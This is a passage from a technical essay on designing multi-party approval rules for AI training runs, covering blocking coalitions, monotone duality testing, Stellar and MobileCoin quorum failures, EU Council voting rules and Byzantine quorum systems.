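One test case in the paper has seven nodes, numbered 0 to 6. Nodes 2 to 6 each require agreement from any five of the seven. If all seven nodes had this rule, blocking would take three of them. But node 0 requires nodes 1 and 2 as well as itself, and node 1 requires three of nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program found 13 minimal blocking sets, and the smallest is node 2 alone.

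The failure of node 2 alone brings down the whole network, even though most of the operators chose settings that could survive two failures. Without node 2, node 0 can no longer accept anything. Node 1 then has only itself and node 3 left of the four nodes on its list, so it stops too. The remaining four nodes stop as well, because each needs five.

Florian and colleagues found the same weakness in larger simulations that used connections between the internet's component networks as a stand-in for trust. Each simulated node required agreement from its more important neighbours. In the simulation based on 1998 data, 15 nodes mattered for agreement, and two of them were enough to block it. In the one based on 2020 data, 36 nodes mattered, and one was enough. If the nodes that mattered had all used the same two-thirds rule, blocking would have taken at least five nodes in the 1998 simulation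 and twelve in the 2020 one.

Approvals can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose that in practice R never signs before reading A3's report. Under the written rule, the three auditors are still interchangeable, but A3 can now stop the run by not reporting. To find the real blocking coalitions, a designer has to include such habits in the rule before applying the removal test.

#### Stellar

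In early 2019, the Stellar foundation could halt the Stellar network on its own. Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019), in *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?*, collected the nodes' settings that January and traced what would happen as nodes failed. Losing two nodes, both run by the foundation, would have stopped all 44 active validators (the nodes that vote on transactions). The foundation had this veto because the other operators all chose to rely on it, though nobody had formally granted it one.

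The foundation's own account, in *Decentralization, double time* (Rice, 2025), agrees with this. Rice writes that operators had little guidance and that the foundation was the only organisation their settings had in common. In 2019 it began encouraging them to rely on four others as well. On 15 May, before the new settings were well established, several of the newly recommended organisations took their validators down for maintenance at the same time, and the network halted for 67 minutes. They had unintentionally formed a blocking coalition, quite possibly without knowing that they could.

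By early 2020 the network depended on seven organisations. Five of them have to agree, so any three can block. Rice reports that the network had not halted again by 2025, even when the foundation's validators had problems for a day. That is decent evidence that the change removed the foundation's accidental veto.

Each of the seven organisations runs three validators, and any two of them can act for it. Two failures therefore stop an organisation from acting, and six failures, two in each of three organisations, halt the network. Yet the network can survive the loss of eleven of its 21 validators if two organisations lose all three and the other five lose one each. Whether a rule with groups still works therefore depends more on which signatories are unavailable than on how many.

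The foundation planned to have 13 organisations by the end of 2025 and to tolerate four failures instead of two, which would raise the smallest blocking coalition from three to five. The Stellar Development Foundation's *MoneyGram, Figure Markets, and Range to Help Secure the Stellar Network* later named three new members. Adding members does not by itself make a network harder to block. If the network grew from seven members to ten and the threshold rose from five to eight, three members could still block.

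#### MobileCoin

Ndolo, Henningsen and Florian (2021), in *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System*, collected the settings of MobileCoin's nodes every hour for three months in 2021. They found ten nodes, each of which required agreement from seven of the other nine. Agreement therefore took eight of the ten nodes, including the node itself, and any three could block it. One organisation, MobileCoin Worldwide, ran three of the nodes, so it could block on its own.

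Lowering every node's requirement by one would raise the smallest blocking set to four nodes, which would have to come from at least two organisations. But it would also make conflicting decisions easier. Under a k-of-n rule, two authorising coalitions share at least 2k − n members, and conflicting decisions can both pass only if all the shared members approve both. The change would reduce this minimum overlap from six members to four. A proper rule therefore prevents conflicting approvals only as long as enough of the shared members are honest.

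Ndolo and colleagues found greater risks when they grouped the nodes by location and hosting company. Seven were in the Netherlands, so a Dutch ban could have halted the network. Microsoft hosted nine, which was also enough to halt it. If Microsoft had taken control of those nodes, which was unlikely, it could have made the network accept conflicting records. The nodes were probably concentrated this way because a security requirement called for a particular kind of Intel processor that few cloud companies offered.

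An approval scheme for AI could gain a hidden veto holder in the same way, especially if it required signatories to use specialised hardware. If A1 and A2 both kept their signing keys with one cloud company, an outage there could stop D's run, even though the company is not a party to the rule.

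## When permitted and blocking coalitions are listed separately

The coalitions that can authorise an action already determine which coalitions can block it, so a separate list of blockers is either redundant or wrong. Laws and contracts may still include one, because a regulator would rather read its veto in a clause than work it out from a list of approvals. The two lists can conflict if different people draft them or a later amendment changes only one.

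Suppose a statute has a *permitted list*, which names the coalitions that may approve a run, and a *blocking list*, which names the coalitions that may stop it. Each list needs only the minimal coalitions. Whenever some parties approve and the rest refuse, the statute should give exactly one answer. It does so if the lists pass two tests:

- **Consistency:** every coalition on the permitted list shares at least one member with every coalition on the blocking list.
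- **Completeness:** for every set of approvers, either that set contains a coalition from the permitted list, or the remaining parties contain a coalition from the blocking list.

If the lists are inconsistent, a permitted coalition can approve the run while a separate blocking coalition refuses it, so the statute both allows and forbids it. If the lists are incomplete, some set of approvers cannot authorise the run, but the remaining parties cannot block it either.

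Lists that pass both tests describe a rule and its dual. Consistency means that every listed blocker passes the overlap test, so it can block. If a coalition can block, then by the removal test the parties outside it cannot authorise, so they contain no permitted coalition. By completeness, the blocking coalition must then contain a listed blocker, so the blocking list omits nothing.

### A contradiction

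In the running example, the permitted list consists of D and R with any two auditors. Suppose another clause lets D, R or any single auditor block the run alone, perhaps because the drafter wanted to protect an auditor who finds something the others missed.

If D, R, A1 and A2 approve the run and A3 refuses, D can cite the permitted list and A3 can cite the blocking list. Both are right, because {D, R, A1, A2} and {A3} have no member in common. The same dispute arises if A1 or A2 refuses instead. Of the four coalitions that could authorise the run, only the one with all five parties cannot be blocked.

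A court could settle the matter by preferring one clause, but it would then be choosing the approval rule. The drafter has to make that choice earlier. If two auditors are enough to approve, one auditor cannot block. To let one auditor block, the drafter must reduce the permitted list to a single coalition of all five parties.

### A gap and three ways to close it

Suppose the permitted list stays the same but the blocking list contains only {D} and {R}. The lists are consistent, since D and R belong to every permitted coalition, but they are incomplete. If only D, R and A1 approve, they are one auditor short of a permitted coalition, but A2 and A3 are not on the blocking list, either separately or together, so the statute neither authorises the run nor stops it.

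The same happens if the only auditor to approve is A2 or A3, or if no auditor approves. These four cases are the whole gap, because if D or R refuses, the blocking list applies. The drafter can close it in three ways that treat the auditors alike:

- **List pairs of auditors as blockers.** The permitted list stays as it is, and the result is the original rule.
- **Require only one auditor.** The permitted list becomes D and R with any one auditor, and all three auditors together join the blocking list.
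- **Require no auditor.** The permitted list becomes {D, R}, and the blocking list stays as it is.

| Who approves | Two auditors can block | Only all three auditors can block | Auditors cannot block |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and R | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| D, R and one auditor | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| D, R and two or three auditors | Approved | Approved | Approved |

Six other monotone rules would also fill the gap, but they favour some auditors over others, for instance by making A1's approval enough on its own while A2 and A3 must act together.

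The three repairs differ substantially. The last one turns the auditors into advisers, which D may have wanted and R may not have noticed. Adding a default clause for undecided runs also amounts to choosing between the repairs. If those runs do not start, the effect is the same as listing pairs of auditors as blockers, and if they may start, the auditors have no power.

### Checking two lists by enumeration

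When there are only a few parties, the surest way to check the lists is to go through every possible set of approvers. For each set, either the approvers should include a permitted coalition or the remaining parties should include a listed blocking coalition, but not both. If both are true, the lists contradict each other. If neither is true, the lists have a gap, because they don't determine whether the action is authorised or blocked.

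With five parties, there are 32 sets to check. The auditors in the running example are interchangeable, so all that matters is whether D approves, whether R approves and how many auditors approve, which leaves 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cases. With twenty parties, there are about a million sets, which is too many to check by hand but easy for a computer.

Counting also provides a quick check. If both lists are correct, the number of coalitions that contain a permitted coalition plus the number that contain a listed blocker equals 2ⁿ. With only {D} and {R} as blockers, four coalitions can authorise and 24 contain D or R. The sum is 28, four short of 32, which matches the four undecided cases. If any one party may block, all 31 non-empty coalitions contain a blocker. The sum is then 35, three too many, which matches the three disputed cases.

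A gap and a contradiction could cancel out in this sum, so it is conclusive only if the lists are already known to be consistent. Consistency is easy to check by comparing each permitted coalition with each listed blocker, which takes 15 comparisons for three permitted coalitions and five blockers.

### Testing long lists

Checking that the two lists are complete becomes difficult when there are too many parties to enumerate every coalition. The task is to decide whether each list describes the dual of the other, which computer scientists call monotone duality testing.

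A single undecided set of approvers proves the answer is no, so *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) places the problem in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Finding the undecided set may take much longer.

The best general method dates from 1996, when Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published two algorithms. The simpler one picks a party and splits the problem into two cases. If the party approves, the algorithm removes it from every permitted coalition and deletes the blockers that include it. If the party refuses, the algorithm removes it from every blocker and deletes the permitted coalitions that include it. The original lists are correct if both shorter pairs are, so the algorithm splits each pair again until the answer is obvious.

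In the lists with the gap, if D refuses, {D} blocks and no permitted coalition remains, so there is no problem on that branch. The same is true if D approves and R refuses. If both approve, the permitted list shrinks to the three pairs of auditors and the blocking list is empty. Nobody can then block, but A1 alone cannot authorise, so the algorithm has found the undecided case of D, R and A1.

If N is the combined size of the lists, the running time of the faster algorithm is N to a power that grows roughly as log N / log log N. Such a running time is called *quasi-polynomial*. The power rises slowly with N, whereas in a polynomial algorithm it is fixed. Leaving constants aside and using base-2 logarithms, the power is about 3 for N = 1,000 and about 4.6 for N = 1,000,000.

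Whether a polynomial algorithm exists was an open question for decades. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) shows that none exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used but unproven assumption implies that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The proof converts such a puzzle into two consistent lists that have a gap exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for gaps would therefore solve the puzzles faster than is possible under the hypothesis. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra first found the proof, and the three researchers then reconstructed, revised and verified it.

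Elbassioni (2026) proves a narrower result without such a hypothesis in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*. For each of the two 1996 algorithms, there are lists on which the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. These are worst cases, and Elbassioni notes that both algorithms have run much faster in practice than their theoretical limits suggest. Polynomial methods exist for some restricted kinds of list. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, these include lists in which no coalition exceeds a fixed size.

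The version of the test that is useful to a drafter returns a missing coalition whenever a list is incomplete. Given the permitted list and the blockers {D} and {R}, it would return a pair of auditors. The drafter adds the pair and runs the test again. After three additions, the fourth run confirms that the list is complete. An approval rule for AI with five or ten parties doesn't need this test, since a computer can list every coalition in a fraction of a second.

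### The Council of the European Union

Bodies with many members usually state conditions instead of listing coalitions. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, had 28 members when *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (Kurz and Napel, 2015) counted 8,248,125 minimal authorising coalitions. The paper's figures also imply 7,179,233 minimal blocking coalitions. A treaty could not list them all, but it can set one condition for approving and another for blocking, and the two conditions can conflict just as lists can.

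According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, most laws need the votes of at least 55 per cent of the Council's current 27 member states, which means 15, and those states must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so every state either approves or opposes a law.

The dual rule's two conditions alone would let any 13 states, or any group of states with more than 35 per cent of the population, block a proposal. The treaty adds that a blocking minority must include at least four members. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), writing for the European Parliament's research service, explain that this is meant to limit larger states' ability to join together and stop proposals.

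#### How the clause creates authorising coalitions

*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025) lists the population shares for 2026. Germany has 18.47 per cent, France 15.18 and Italy 13.19, a total of 46.84 per cent. If these three oppose a law and the other 24 states support it, the supporters easily meet the condition on the number of states but represent only 53.16 per cent of the population, below the required 65.

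Without the extra clause, the law would fail. With it, the three opponents are one state short of a blocking minority. That rule alone would leave 24 states unable to approve the law and three unable to block it, so the treaty adds that the qualified majority is then "deemed attained". The clause about blocking therefore creates a new authorising coalition, because the 24 states can pass the law despite failing the population test.

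On the 2026 figures it creates 20 of them. No two states have more than 35 per cent of the population, so any 25 states pass the population test anyway. Twenty groups of three do exceed 35 per cent:

- Germany and France with any one of the 13 next largest states, from Italy down to Bulgaria
- Germany and Italy with Spain, Poland, Romania or the Netherlands
- Germany, Spain and Poland
- France and Italy with Spain or Poland

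Each group leaves 24 states that can authorise a law only because of the clause. The full rule and its dual are:

- Authorise: at least 15 states AND (at least 65 per cent of the population OR at least 24 states)
- Block: at least 13 states OR (more than 35 per cent of the population AND at least 4 states)

The Council updates the population figures every year, so the authorising coalitions can change without a treaty amendment. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) counts 21 affected coalitions on the 2022 data and 22 on the 2023 data. Germany, France and Bulgaria are on the current list with 35.07 per cent of the population, while Germany, France and Denmark miss it with 34.97 per cent.

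The clause also makes the rule harder to express in points. Without it, two weighted votes are enough, one counting states and the other population. Kurz and Napel proved that the rule with the clause, for the 28 members of the time, needs at least seven weighted votes if a coalition must win all of them. Only three are needed if the votes can also be combined with OR.

#### Does the clause matter?

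Petróczy and Csató leave the clause out of their calculations because its effect on voting power is negligible. It disqualifies 21 blocking coalitions out of more than 67 million. This is a fair reason to ignore it in an average over all coalitions, but those 21 are the ones the clause was written to stop. They consist of a few large states, sometimes with one smaller partner.

The vote on the EU's AI Act is an example. EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act*, from a network of digital rights groups, reported that France and Germany had tried to form a blocking minority. According to the IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, Austria and Italy also had reservations. On the 2022 figures, France and Germany had 33.75 per cent of the EU's population, which was too little to block the Act. Adding Italy would have brought them to 47.07 per cent, but they would still have been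 one state short. Either Austria, with 2 per cent of the population, or Malta, with 0.12 per cent, would then have completed the blocking minority. The states' representatives approved the Act unanimously in February 2024.

#### Variants and paraphrases

The minimum of four does not apply when a proposal comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief. For these proposals, Article 238 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) requires 72 per cent of the states, again with 65 per cent of the population, and sets no minimum size for a blocking minority. Germany, France and Italy could therefore block such a proposal by themselves.

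If only some states take part in an ordinary vote, the article replaces the fixed number with a formula. A blocking minority needs the smallest number of members that can together exceed 35 per cent of the participating population, plus one. For all 27 states this gives three plus one, which matches the fixed number of four. In the euro area, Germany and France alone have more than 40 per cent of the population, so the formula gives two plus one. A formula seems safer than a fixed number for any body whose membership may change, including an international licensing body for AI.

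Even a careful summary can introduce errors. Poptcheva and Devaney describe a blocking coalition as at least four states with at least 35 per cent of the population. If this is read as a complete definition, it leaves out the 13 smallest states, which can block together although they have less than 10 per cent of the population. It also creates a contradiction at exactly 35 per cent, because the other states then have the 65 per cent they need to approve. The second error will probably never matter for populations in the millions, but with a handful of votes, "at least" and "more than" can easily give different results.

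The Council also lets some coalitions delay a decision without blocking it. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, opponents may ask for a postponement if they reach 55 per cent of what they would need to block, counted either in states or in population. The population threshold is therefore 19.25 per cent of the EU, which Germany and Croatia reach together. This does not contradict the other states' power to approve as long as the postponement ends, but a postponement without a limit would give Germany and Croatia a veto.

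#### The same clause in the running example

Copying the Council's clause into the running example would do more harm than it does in the Council. Suppose a drafter worries about an obstinate regulator and adds that a blocking coalition must have at least two members, or the run counts as approved. Although the permitted list is unchanged, the rule becomes a four-of-five threshold. D and the three auditors can now authorise the run without R, as the drafter intended, but R and the three auditors can also authorise it without D.

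A narrower clause avoids this. It lets R block only together with at least one auditor, while D keeps its veto and any two auditors can still block. The only coalition this adds to the permitted list is D with all three auditors.

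## Building a rule from forbidden coalitions and tolerated absences

People who draft an approval rule often start from their worries. They may fear that D, which pays the auditors, could get all three to sign whatever it wants, so that coalition should not be able to authorise a run. They may also fear that a run everyone else considers safe will stall because one auditor is ill, so a single auditor should not be able to block it.

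A *forbidden coalition* is a coalition that the designer has decided must never be able to authorise an action by itself. Typical reasons are common ownership, payment, or a regulator that has come to serve the industry it regulates. A *tolerated absence* is a coalition whose absence or refusal must not stop the action. The reason may be illness, a government shutdown or obstruction. By the removal test, denying this coalition the power to block means that everybody outside it must be able to authorise.

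Each list needs only the largest coalitions. If D and all three auditors cannot authorise under a monotone rule, then D and one auditor cannot either. If a run can go ahead when two auditors are absent, it can go ahead when only one is.

If a rule counts only approvals, A3's missing signature has the same effect whether A3 is on holiday or has found a serious danger. A designer who tolerates A3's absence therefore also removes A3's power to stop a run alone.

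### When a rule can satisfy both lists

A monotone rule that satisfies both lists exists if and only if no forbidden coalition and tolerated absence together include every party.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a forbidden coalition F and a tolerated absence T together include everyone. If the members of T stay away, all the remaining parties belong to F. Because T is a tolerated absence, these remaining parties must be able to authorise. By monotonicity, F can then authorise too, which contradicts F being forbidden.

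Now suppose that no forbidden coalition and tolerated absence together include every party. Let a coalition authorise exactly when it contains everyone outside some tolerated absence. This rule is monotone and satisfies the absence list by construction. It also satisfies the forbidden list. If a forbidden coalition F could authorise, it would contain everyone outside some tolerated absence T, so F and T would together include every party, which contradicts the assumption.

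The condition is easy to check by comparing each forbidden coalition with each tolerated absence, so ten of each need only 100 comparisons. Testing whether a permitted list and a blocking list are complete can be much harder, because those lists must cover every case. Forbidden coalitions and tolerated absences only have to be compatible, and they may leave many coalitions undecided.

### The strictest and the most permissive rule

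The rule in the proof is the strictest one that satisfies the lists. Any monotone rule that tolerates the absence of T must let everyone outside T authorise, and so must let every larger coalition authorise too. (The absence list should always include the empty coalition, meaning that nobody is absent. Otherwise the list could be empty, and the strictest rule would never authorise anything.)

The most permissive rule lets every coalition authorise unless all its members belong to a single forbidden coalition. A monotone rule satisfies both lists exactly when it lets every coalition authorise that the strictest rule allows, and none that the most permissive rule excludes.

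In the running example, suppose the designer forbids {D, A1, A2, A3} and tolerates the absence of any one auditor. R is in neither the forbidden coalition nor any tolerated absence, so a rule exists. Each tolerated absence leaves D, R and two auditors, so the strictest rule is the one we have used so far.

The most permissive rule that satisfies both lists lets any coalition that includes R authorise, even R alone, though nobody would want R to start D's run by itself. There are 123 monotone rules that satisfy the two lists. If the designer also forbids {R, A1, A2, A3}, because outsiders should not start D's run, only nine remain. They all require D and R, and differ only in what happens when one auditor or none approves. These are the nine rules that could have closed the earlier gap between the permitted and blocking lists.

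A designer who also fears that D could win over R and one auditor can forbid any coalition of D, R and a single auditor, which leaves only the original rule. Working out the most permissive rule is a good way to find omissions in the forbidden list, because it shows the worst rule a drafter could write without breaking any stated requirement. Working out the strictest rule is likewise a good way to find omissions in the absence list.

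### When the regulator may be absent

Suppose a budget dispute closes R for two months, and the government wants approved training to continue. The designer adds {R} to the tolerated absences. But {R} and the forbidden coalition {D, A1, A2, A3} together include all five parties, so no monotone rule satisfies both lists. Training could continue only if the remaining four parties could authorise it, and the designer does not trust those four to decide together.

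No wording of the rule can avoid this. The designer can make runs wait for R, let D and the auditors it pays decide without R, or add someone who belongs to neither coalition.

Suppose a second regulator, R2, joins the existing one, R1. The forbidden coalition is still {D, A1, A2, A3}, and the designer tolerates the absence of either regulator or of any one auditor. If one regulator is away, the other is still outside the forbidden coalition, so a rule now exists.

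Which rule it is depends on whether absences can coincide. If only one party may be away at a time, the strictest rule requires D and at least four of the other five. If one regulator and one auditor may be away together, the strictest rule is:

D AND (R1 OR R2) AND at least two of A1, A2, A3

This has the same form as the rule in which an appeal body could stand in for R, so no system of points can express it.

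Neither version tolerates the absence of both regulators at once, and none could, because D and the auditors would again be the only parties left. The second regulator therefore helps only if it can stay open when the first one closes. If both depend on the same budget, one dispute can close them both, so the absence list should contain {R1, R2} and the original problem returns.

It also lets D choose between regulators, so under the formula above, D no longer needs R1 if it has captured R2. The designer might want to forbid {D, R2, A1, A2, A3}, but that coalition contains every party except R1, so forbidding it would block all approvals whenever R1 is absent. Two regulators cannot protect against both the capture of one and the absence of the other, but three can if the rule requires approval from two of them. D then needs a second regulator even if it has captured one, and if one regulator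 closes, the other two can still approve.

### Counting colluders and absentees

When the parties are much alike, a designer may be able to say only that any t of them might collude and any u might be absent. A k-of-n rule prevents the colluders from authorising an action by themselves if k is more than t, and it still allows authorisation despite the absences if k is at most n − u. So k can be anything from t + 1 to n − u, and a suitable k exists whenever t + u is less than n.

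With seven parties, two possible colluders and two possible absentees, k can be 3, 4 or 5. Approval becomes harder as k increases.

The colluders may also sign two incompatible plans. Suppose k is 4 and parties 1 and 2 are dishonest. They approve one version of a run with parties 3 and 4, and a different version with parties 5 and 6. Each version has four signatures, although no honest party has signed both.

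Any two coalitions of k parties share at least 2k − n members. To guarantee that one of those shared members is honest, 2k − n must be more than t, so k must be more than (n + t)/2. With seven parties (n = 7) and two colluders (t = 2), k must be more than 4.5. Only five parties are available when two are absent, so k can be at most 5, and 5 is the only choice. The table shows the choices for other numbers of parties, with up to two colluders and two absentees.

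| Parties | k that stops colluders and survives absences | k that also guarantees an honest shared member |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | None |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 6 | 3 or 4 | None |
| 7 | 3, 4 or 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 to 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 to 7 | 6 or 7 |

In general, the stronger guarantee requires n > t + 2u. The u is doubled because each of the two approvals may lack a different group of u parties.

The same reasoning works for lists. If T1 and T2 are tolerated absences, everyone outside T1 can approve one plan and everyone outside T2 can approve another. Only the parties outside both T1 and T2 take part in both approvals, and if they all belong to one forbidden coalition, they may all be dishonest. A rule can therefore guarantee that any two approvals share an honest member if and only if no forbidden coalition and two tolerated absences together include every party. When this condition holds,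 the strictest rule always provides the guarantee, but a more permissive one may not.

The running example fails this test if the designer counts D, R and A1 as a possible collusion, because those three, together with the separate absences of A2 and A3, cover all five parties. D, R and A1 could sign two versions of a run, show one to A2 and the other to A3, and obtain enough signatures for both. Adding a fourth auditor and requiring three of the four to sign would fix this. Any two groups of three auditors would share at least two members, at most one of them colluding, so an honest auditor would have to sign both versions. The protection probably isn't worth another auditor's fee, since the attack needs a corrupt regulator and honest auditors who never compare what they signed.

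### Parties that may fail together

Computer scientists met this problem when they began to keep copies of the same data on several servers, some of which an attacker might control. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, represent the danger as a list of *fail-prone sets*. At least one of these sets must contain all the servers that have failed. "Byzantine" means that a failed server may do anything, including send false information. Quorums are again the authorising coalitions.

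In their model, one list specifies both the forbidden coalitions and the tolerated absences, because a server under an attacker's control can either lie or stay silent. The existence condition then requires that no two sets on the list together include every party, and the condition for an honest shared member requires that no three do.

Malkhi and Reiter give the three-set condition for data that carry digital signatures. If any f of n servers may fail, n must be more than 3f, and a quorum can have (n + f + 1)/2 members, rounded up. For seven servers and two failures, this gives a quorum of five, as above.

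Without signatures, the quorums must meet a four-set condition, and n must be more than 4f. A faulty server may then invent data, so any two quorums must share more honest servers than there could be faulty ones. Tolerating two failures would require nine servers and quorums of seven. An approval scheme that relied on the parties' memory of what they agreed to would have the same problem, which is a good reason to make them sign an exact description of the run.

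Cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer reached similar conditions in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, where they studied when players can compute a joint result from secret inputs although some of them are corrupt. If the corrupt players follow the procedure but pool what they learn, no two corruptible sets must together include all the players. If the corrupt players can also cheat, this must hold for any three corruptible sets. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, point out that the two pairs of researchers independently introduced the same kind of list.

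Using the same list for forbidden coalitions and tolerated absences suits servers better than institutions. In the running example, {D, A1, A2, A3} is a forbidden coalition. With a single list, the designer would also have to tolerate its absence, and R could then start D's run alone. D's refusal should always stop the run, so the two lists have to differ.

*MPC vs. SFE*, a later cryptographic paper by Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues, also distinguishes players whom an attacker controls, players whose secrets it can only read, and players whom it can only crash. The paper cites an earlier result that perfect security is possible if and only if three times the number in the first group, plus twice the second, plus the third, is less than n. An absent player thus counts a third as much as a dishonest one. Those weights don't carry over to approval, because they are also meant to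 protect secret inputs and rely on everyone noticing when an expected message fails to arrive. In an approval scheme without a firm deadline, a slow auditor can't be distinguished from one that will never answer. In the approval condition n > t + 2u, an absence counts twice as much as a colluder.

#### Groups with one owner

Fail-prone sets can also record that some parties are likely to fail together. Malkhi and Reiter mention servers that are close to each other, run the same software or belong to one administrative domain. They also consider servers that form separate clusters, with at most one cluster failing at a time. Each cluster then counts as a single server, and the three-set condition requires at least four clusters.

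Suppose twelve audit firms belong to three parent companies, any of which might corrupt or close all its firms. The three companies together control every auditor, so no rule based on these firms alone can allow approval when one company's firms are closed and also guarantee that any two approving coalitions share an honest member. Four parent companies would be enough if approval required one designated firm from each of any three.

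#### Should the lists be public?

A list of feared coalitions is also useful to an attacker, because it shows which combinations of failures the system was not built to survive. Malkhi and Reiter therefore describe a version in which users don't know the list and accept the most common answer. It needs n to be at least 5f, and they concede that it only somewhat obscures the weaknesses and may not be secure in any formal sense. An approval rule written into a statute can't be hidden. Anyone who reads the running example's rule can see that D need only bribe R and two auditors. The designer has to assume that a corrupt developer will work this out, and put the cheapest such coalition on the forbidden list if it seems at all plausible.

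### Parties that disagree about whom to trust

So far, one designer has decided which coalitions to fear, but the parties to an international scheme may disagree about this. Suppose states X and Y each appoint a regulator and an auditor. Each state fears that the other's two bodies will collude or withdraw together, but would accept an approval from its own two. These two coalitions have no member in common, so they could approve contradictory plans, and each state would think that its own rule had worked.

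Cachin and Tackmann study systems in which each party has its own list of fail-prone sets. Their condition for compatibility again involves three sets: one from one party's list, one from another party's list, and one that both parties think could fail. If no three such sets together include everyone, each party can choose the coalitions it will accept so that all the choices are compatible.

The lists of X and Y fail this test because the two feared pairs already include all four bodies. Adding an inspectorate N that neither state fears solves the problem. X can then accept approval from its own two bodies together with N, and Y can do the same with its own two, so any two approvals have N in common. The scheme depends heavily on N's honesty, and N can block every action by staying away.

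#### Honest parties with the wrong list

An honest party may fail to foresee who will cheat. Cachin and Tackmann call such a party naive, and they call an honest party wise if its list covered the actual failures. In one of their examples, five parties store a shared value. Party 1 expects at most one of the others to fail, but parties 2 and 4 both do. Party 1 saves a new value with everyone except party 3, which is enough by party 1's list. Party 3 then checks its own copy and those of parties 2 and 4, which is enough by party 3's list, and gets the old value.

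Party 3 had foreseen that both might fail, but party 1's mistake still misled it. If the value were the status of a recently withdrawn approval, party 3 would believe that the run was still authorised. So when each party can choose whom to trust, one party's bad choice can mislead the others.

Experience with the XRP Ledger, a payment network whose validators may each choose a list of validators whose votes they count, offers similar evidence. According to Cachin and Tackmann, early work suggested that any two validators' lists needed to overlap by at least 20 per cent, but later analyses raised this to more than 40 per cent and then to at least 90. The last analysis also found that the network could get stuck unless all the lists were the same. Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, add that companies and communities around both this network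 and Stellar publish recommended lists, and that the result resembles a centralised system with one shared list.

#### Turning many lists into one rule

Two recent papers examine whether separate lists have any advantage over a shared one. Earlier methods for reaching agreement with separate lists relied on a *guild*, a group of wise parties that includes, for each member, a coalition which that member accepts. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a guild exists, a single shared list would serve every party at least as well.

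The result in *Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) covers more situations. It uses an honest party's *depth* to measure how far that party can rely on others. A party has depth one if it accepts some coalition whose members are all honest, depth two if it accepts some coalition whose members all have depth at least one, and so on.

The shared rule is built by starting with any coalition that some party accepts and replacing each member with a coalition that this member accepts. The combined group can authorise an action under the shared rule. Repeating this for every possible choice gives all the authorising coalitions. If each party's list was compatible with the others', then in every situation that leaves at least one party with depth two, any two authorising coalitions share an honest member, and at least one authorising coalition consists only of honest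 parties.

For X and Y, let each state's bodies use that state's list. Suppose N fears that either state's pair might fail, so it accepts itself together with either pair. The procedure then gives:

N AND ((X's regulator AND X's auditor) OR (Y's regulator AND Y's auditor))

Neither feared pair can authorise a run alone, and the remaining bodies can still authorise one if either pair withdraws. Neither state has a veto, because each state's list of tolerated absences includes the other's bodies. If X insists on a veto, Y has to accept that X's bodies can block every run.

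Amores-Sesar and colleagues also prove that no such procedure can cover every situation in which the greatest depth is one. In one situation from their example, three of the five parties (3, 4 and 5) have failed. Party 1 has depth one because it accepts a coalition of itself and party 2, but every coalition that party 2 accepts includes a failed party. Separate lists tolerate this situation, but a shared rule cannot tolerate both it and the other situations in the example. This limit matters little, because parties at depth one cannot reach consensus, a single decision that all of them accept. They can only do simpler tasks, such as ensuring that no two of them accept different versions of one sender's message.

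A joint approval is useful only if the parties agree on whether it has happened, so it seems much closer to consensus than to the simpler tasks. The theorem is therefore a good argument for writing one shared rule even if the parties distrust different people. A second argument is that standard procedures can fail without a shared rule. In *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust (Extended Version)*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) put separate lists into a well-known three-round protocol for collecting the parties' inputs, and found a case in which the parties no longer got the common core of inputs that the protocol is supposed to guarantee.

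A practical weakness of the conversion is that every party must know the others' lists. A party can lie about its list or give different parties different versions. Amores-Sesar and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work when each party knows only its own list. A state may want to keep its list secret to avoid announcing that it considers an ally's regulator corrupt. It might also exaggerate its fears so that approval is harder to get without its own bodies.

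Senn and Cachin describe the difficulty as a Catch-22, because the parties need compatible lists before they can work together to agree on compatible lists. They offer a menu of lists that are guaranteed to be compatible. The parties' attributes, such as location and operating system, are known, and each party chooses the attribute it thinks best predicts which parties will fail together. One state might worry most about auditors from the same country, and another about auditors with the same source of funds. Each would pick its list without consulting the other, and the lists would still be compatible.

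The construction needs exactly one party for every combination of attribute values, and Senn and Cachin consider only attributes with at least four possible values. Two attributes therefore require at least sixteen parties, such as one auditor for each combination of four countries and four kinds of funding. That is probably too many to approve a training run, and a smaller group would have to negotiate its lists directly.

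## Silence, objections and deadlines

The rules so far count only approvals, so they treat a party that has found a danger the same as one that has not replied. An *objection* is an active vote against an action. Silence is neither an approval nor an objection, so the designer has to decide how to count it.

### Two defaults

Suppose D applies to start a run. R and A1 approve, A2 objects, and A3 never replies. If the default is *stopped unless approved*, the run cannot start, because only one auditor has approved.

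Now suppose the default is *allowed unless objected to*. R alone or any two auditors can still stop the run, but they have to object. Only one auditor has objected, so the run starts.

The two defaults give the same result whenever everybody answers. Once D has applied, R and the three auditors can each approve, object or stay silent, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The run starts under both defaults in 7 combinations and under neither in 41. In the other 33, whether the run starts depends on the default. These include the case where R and all the auditors are silent.

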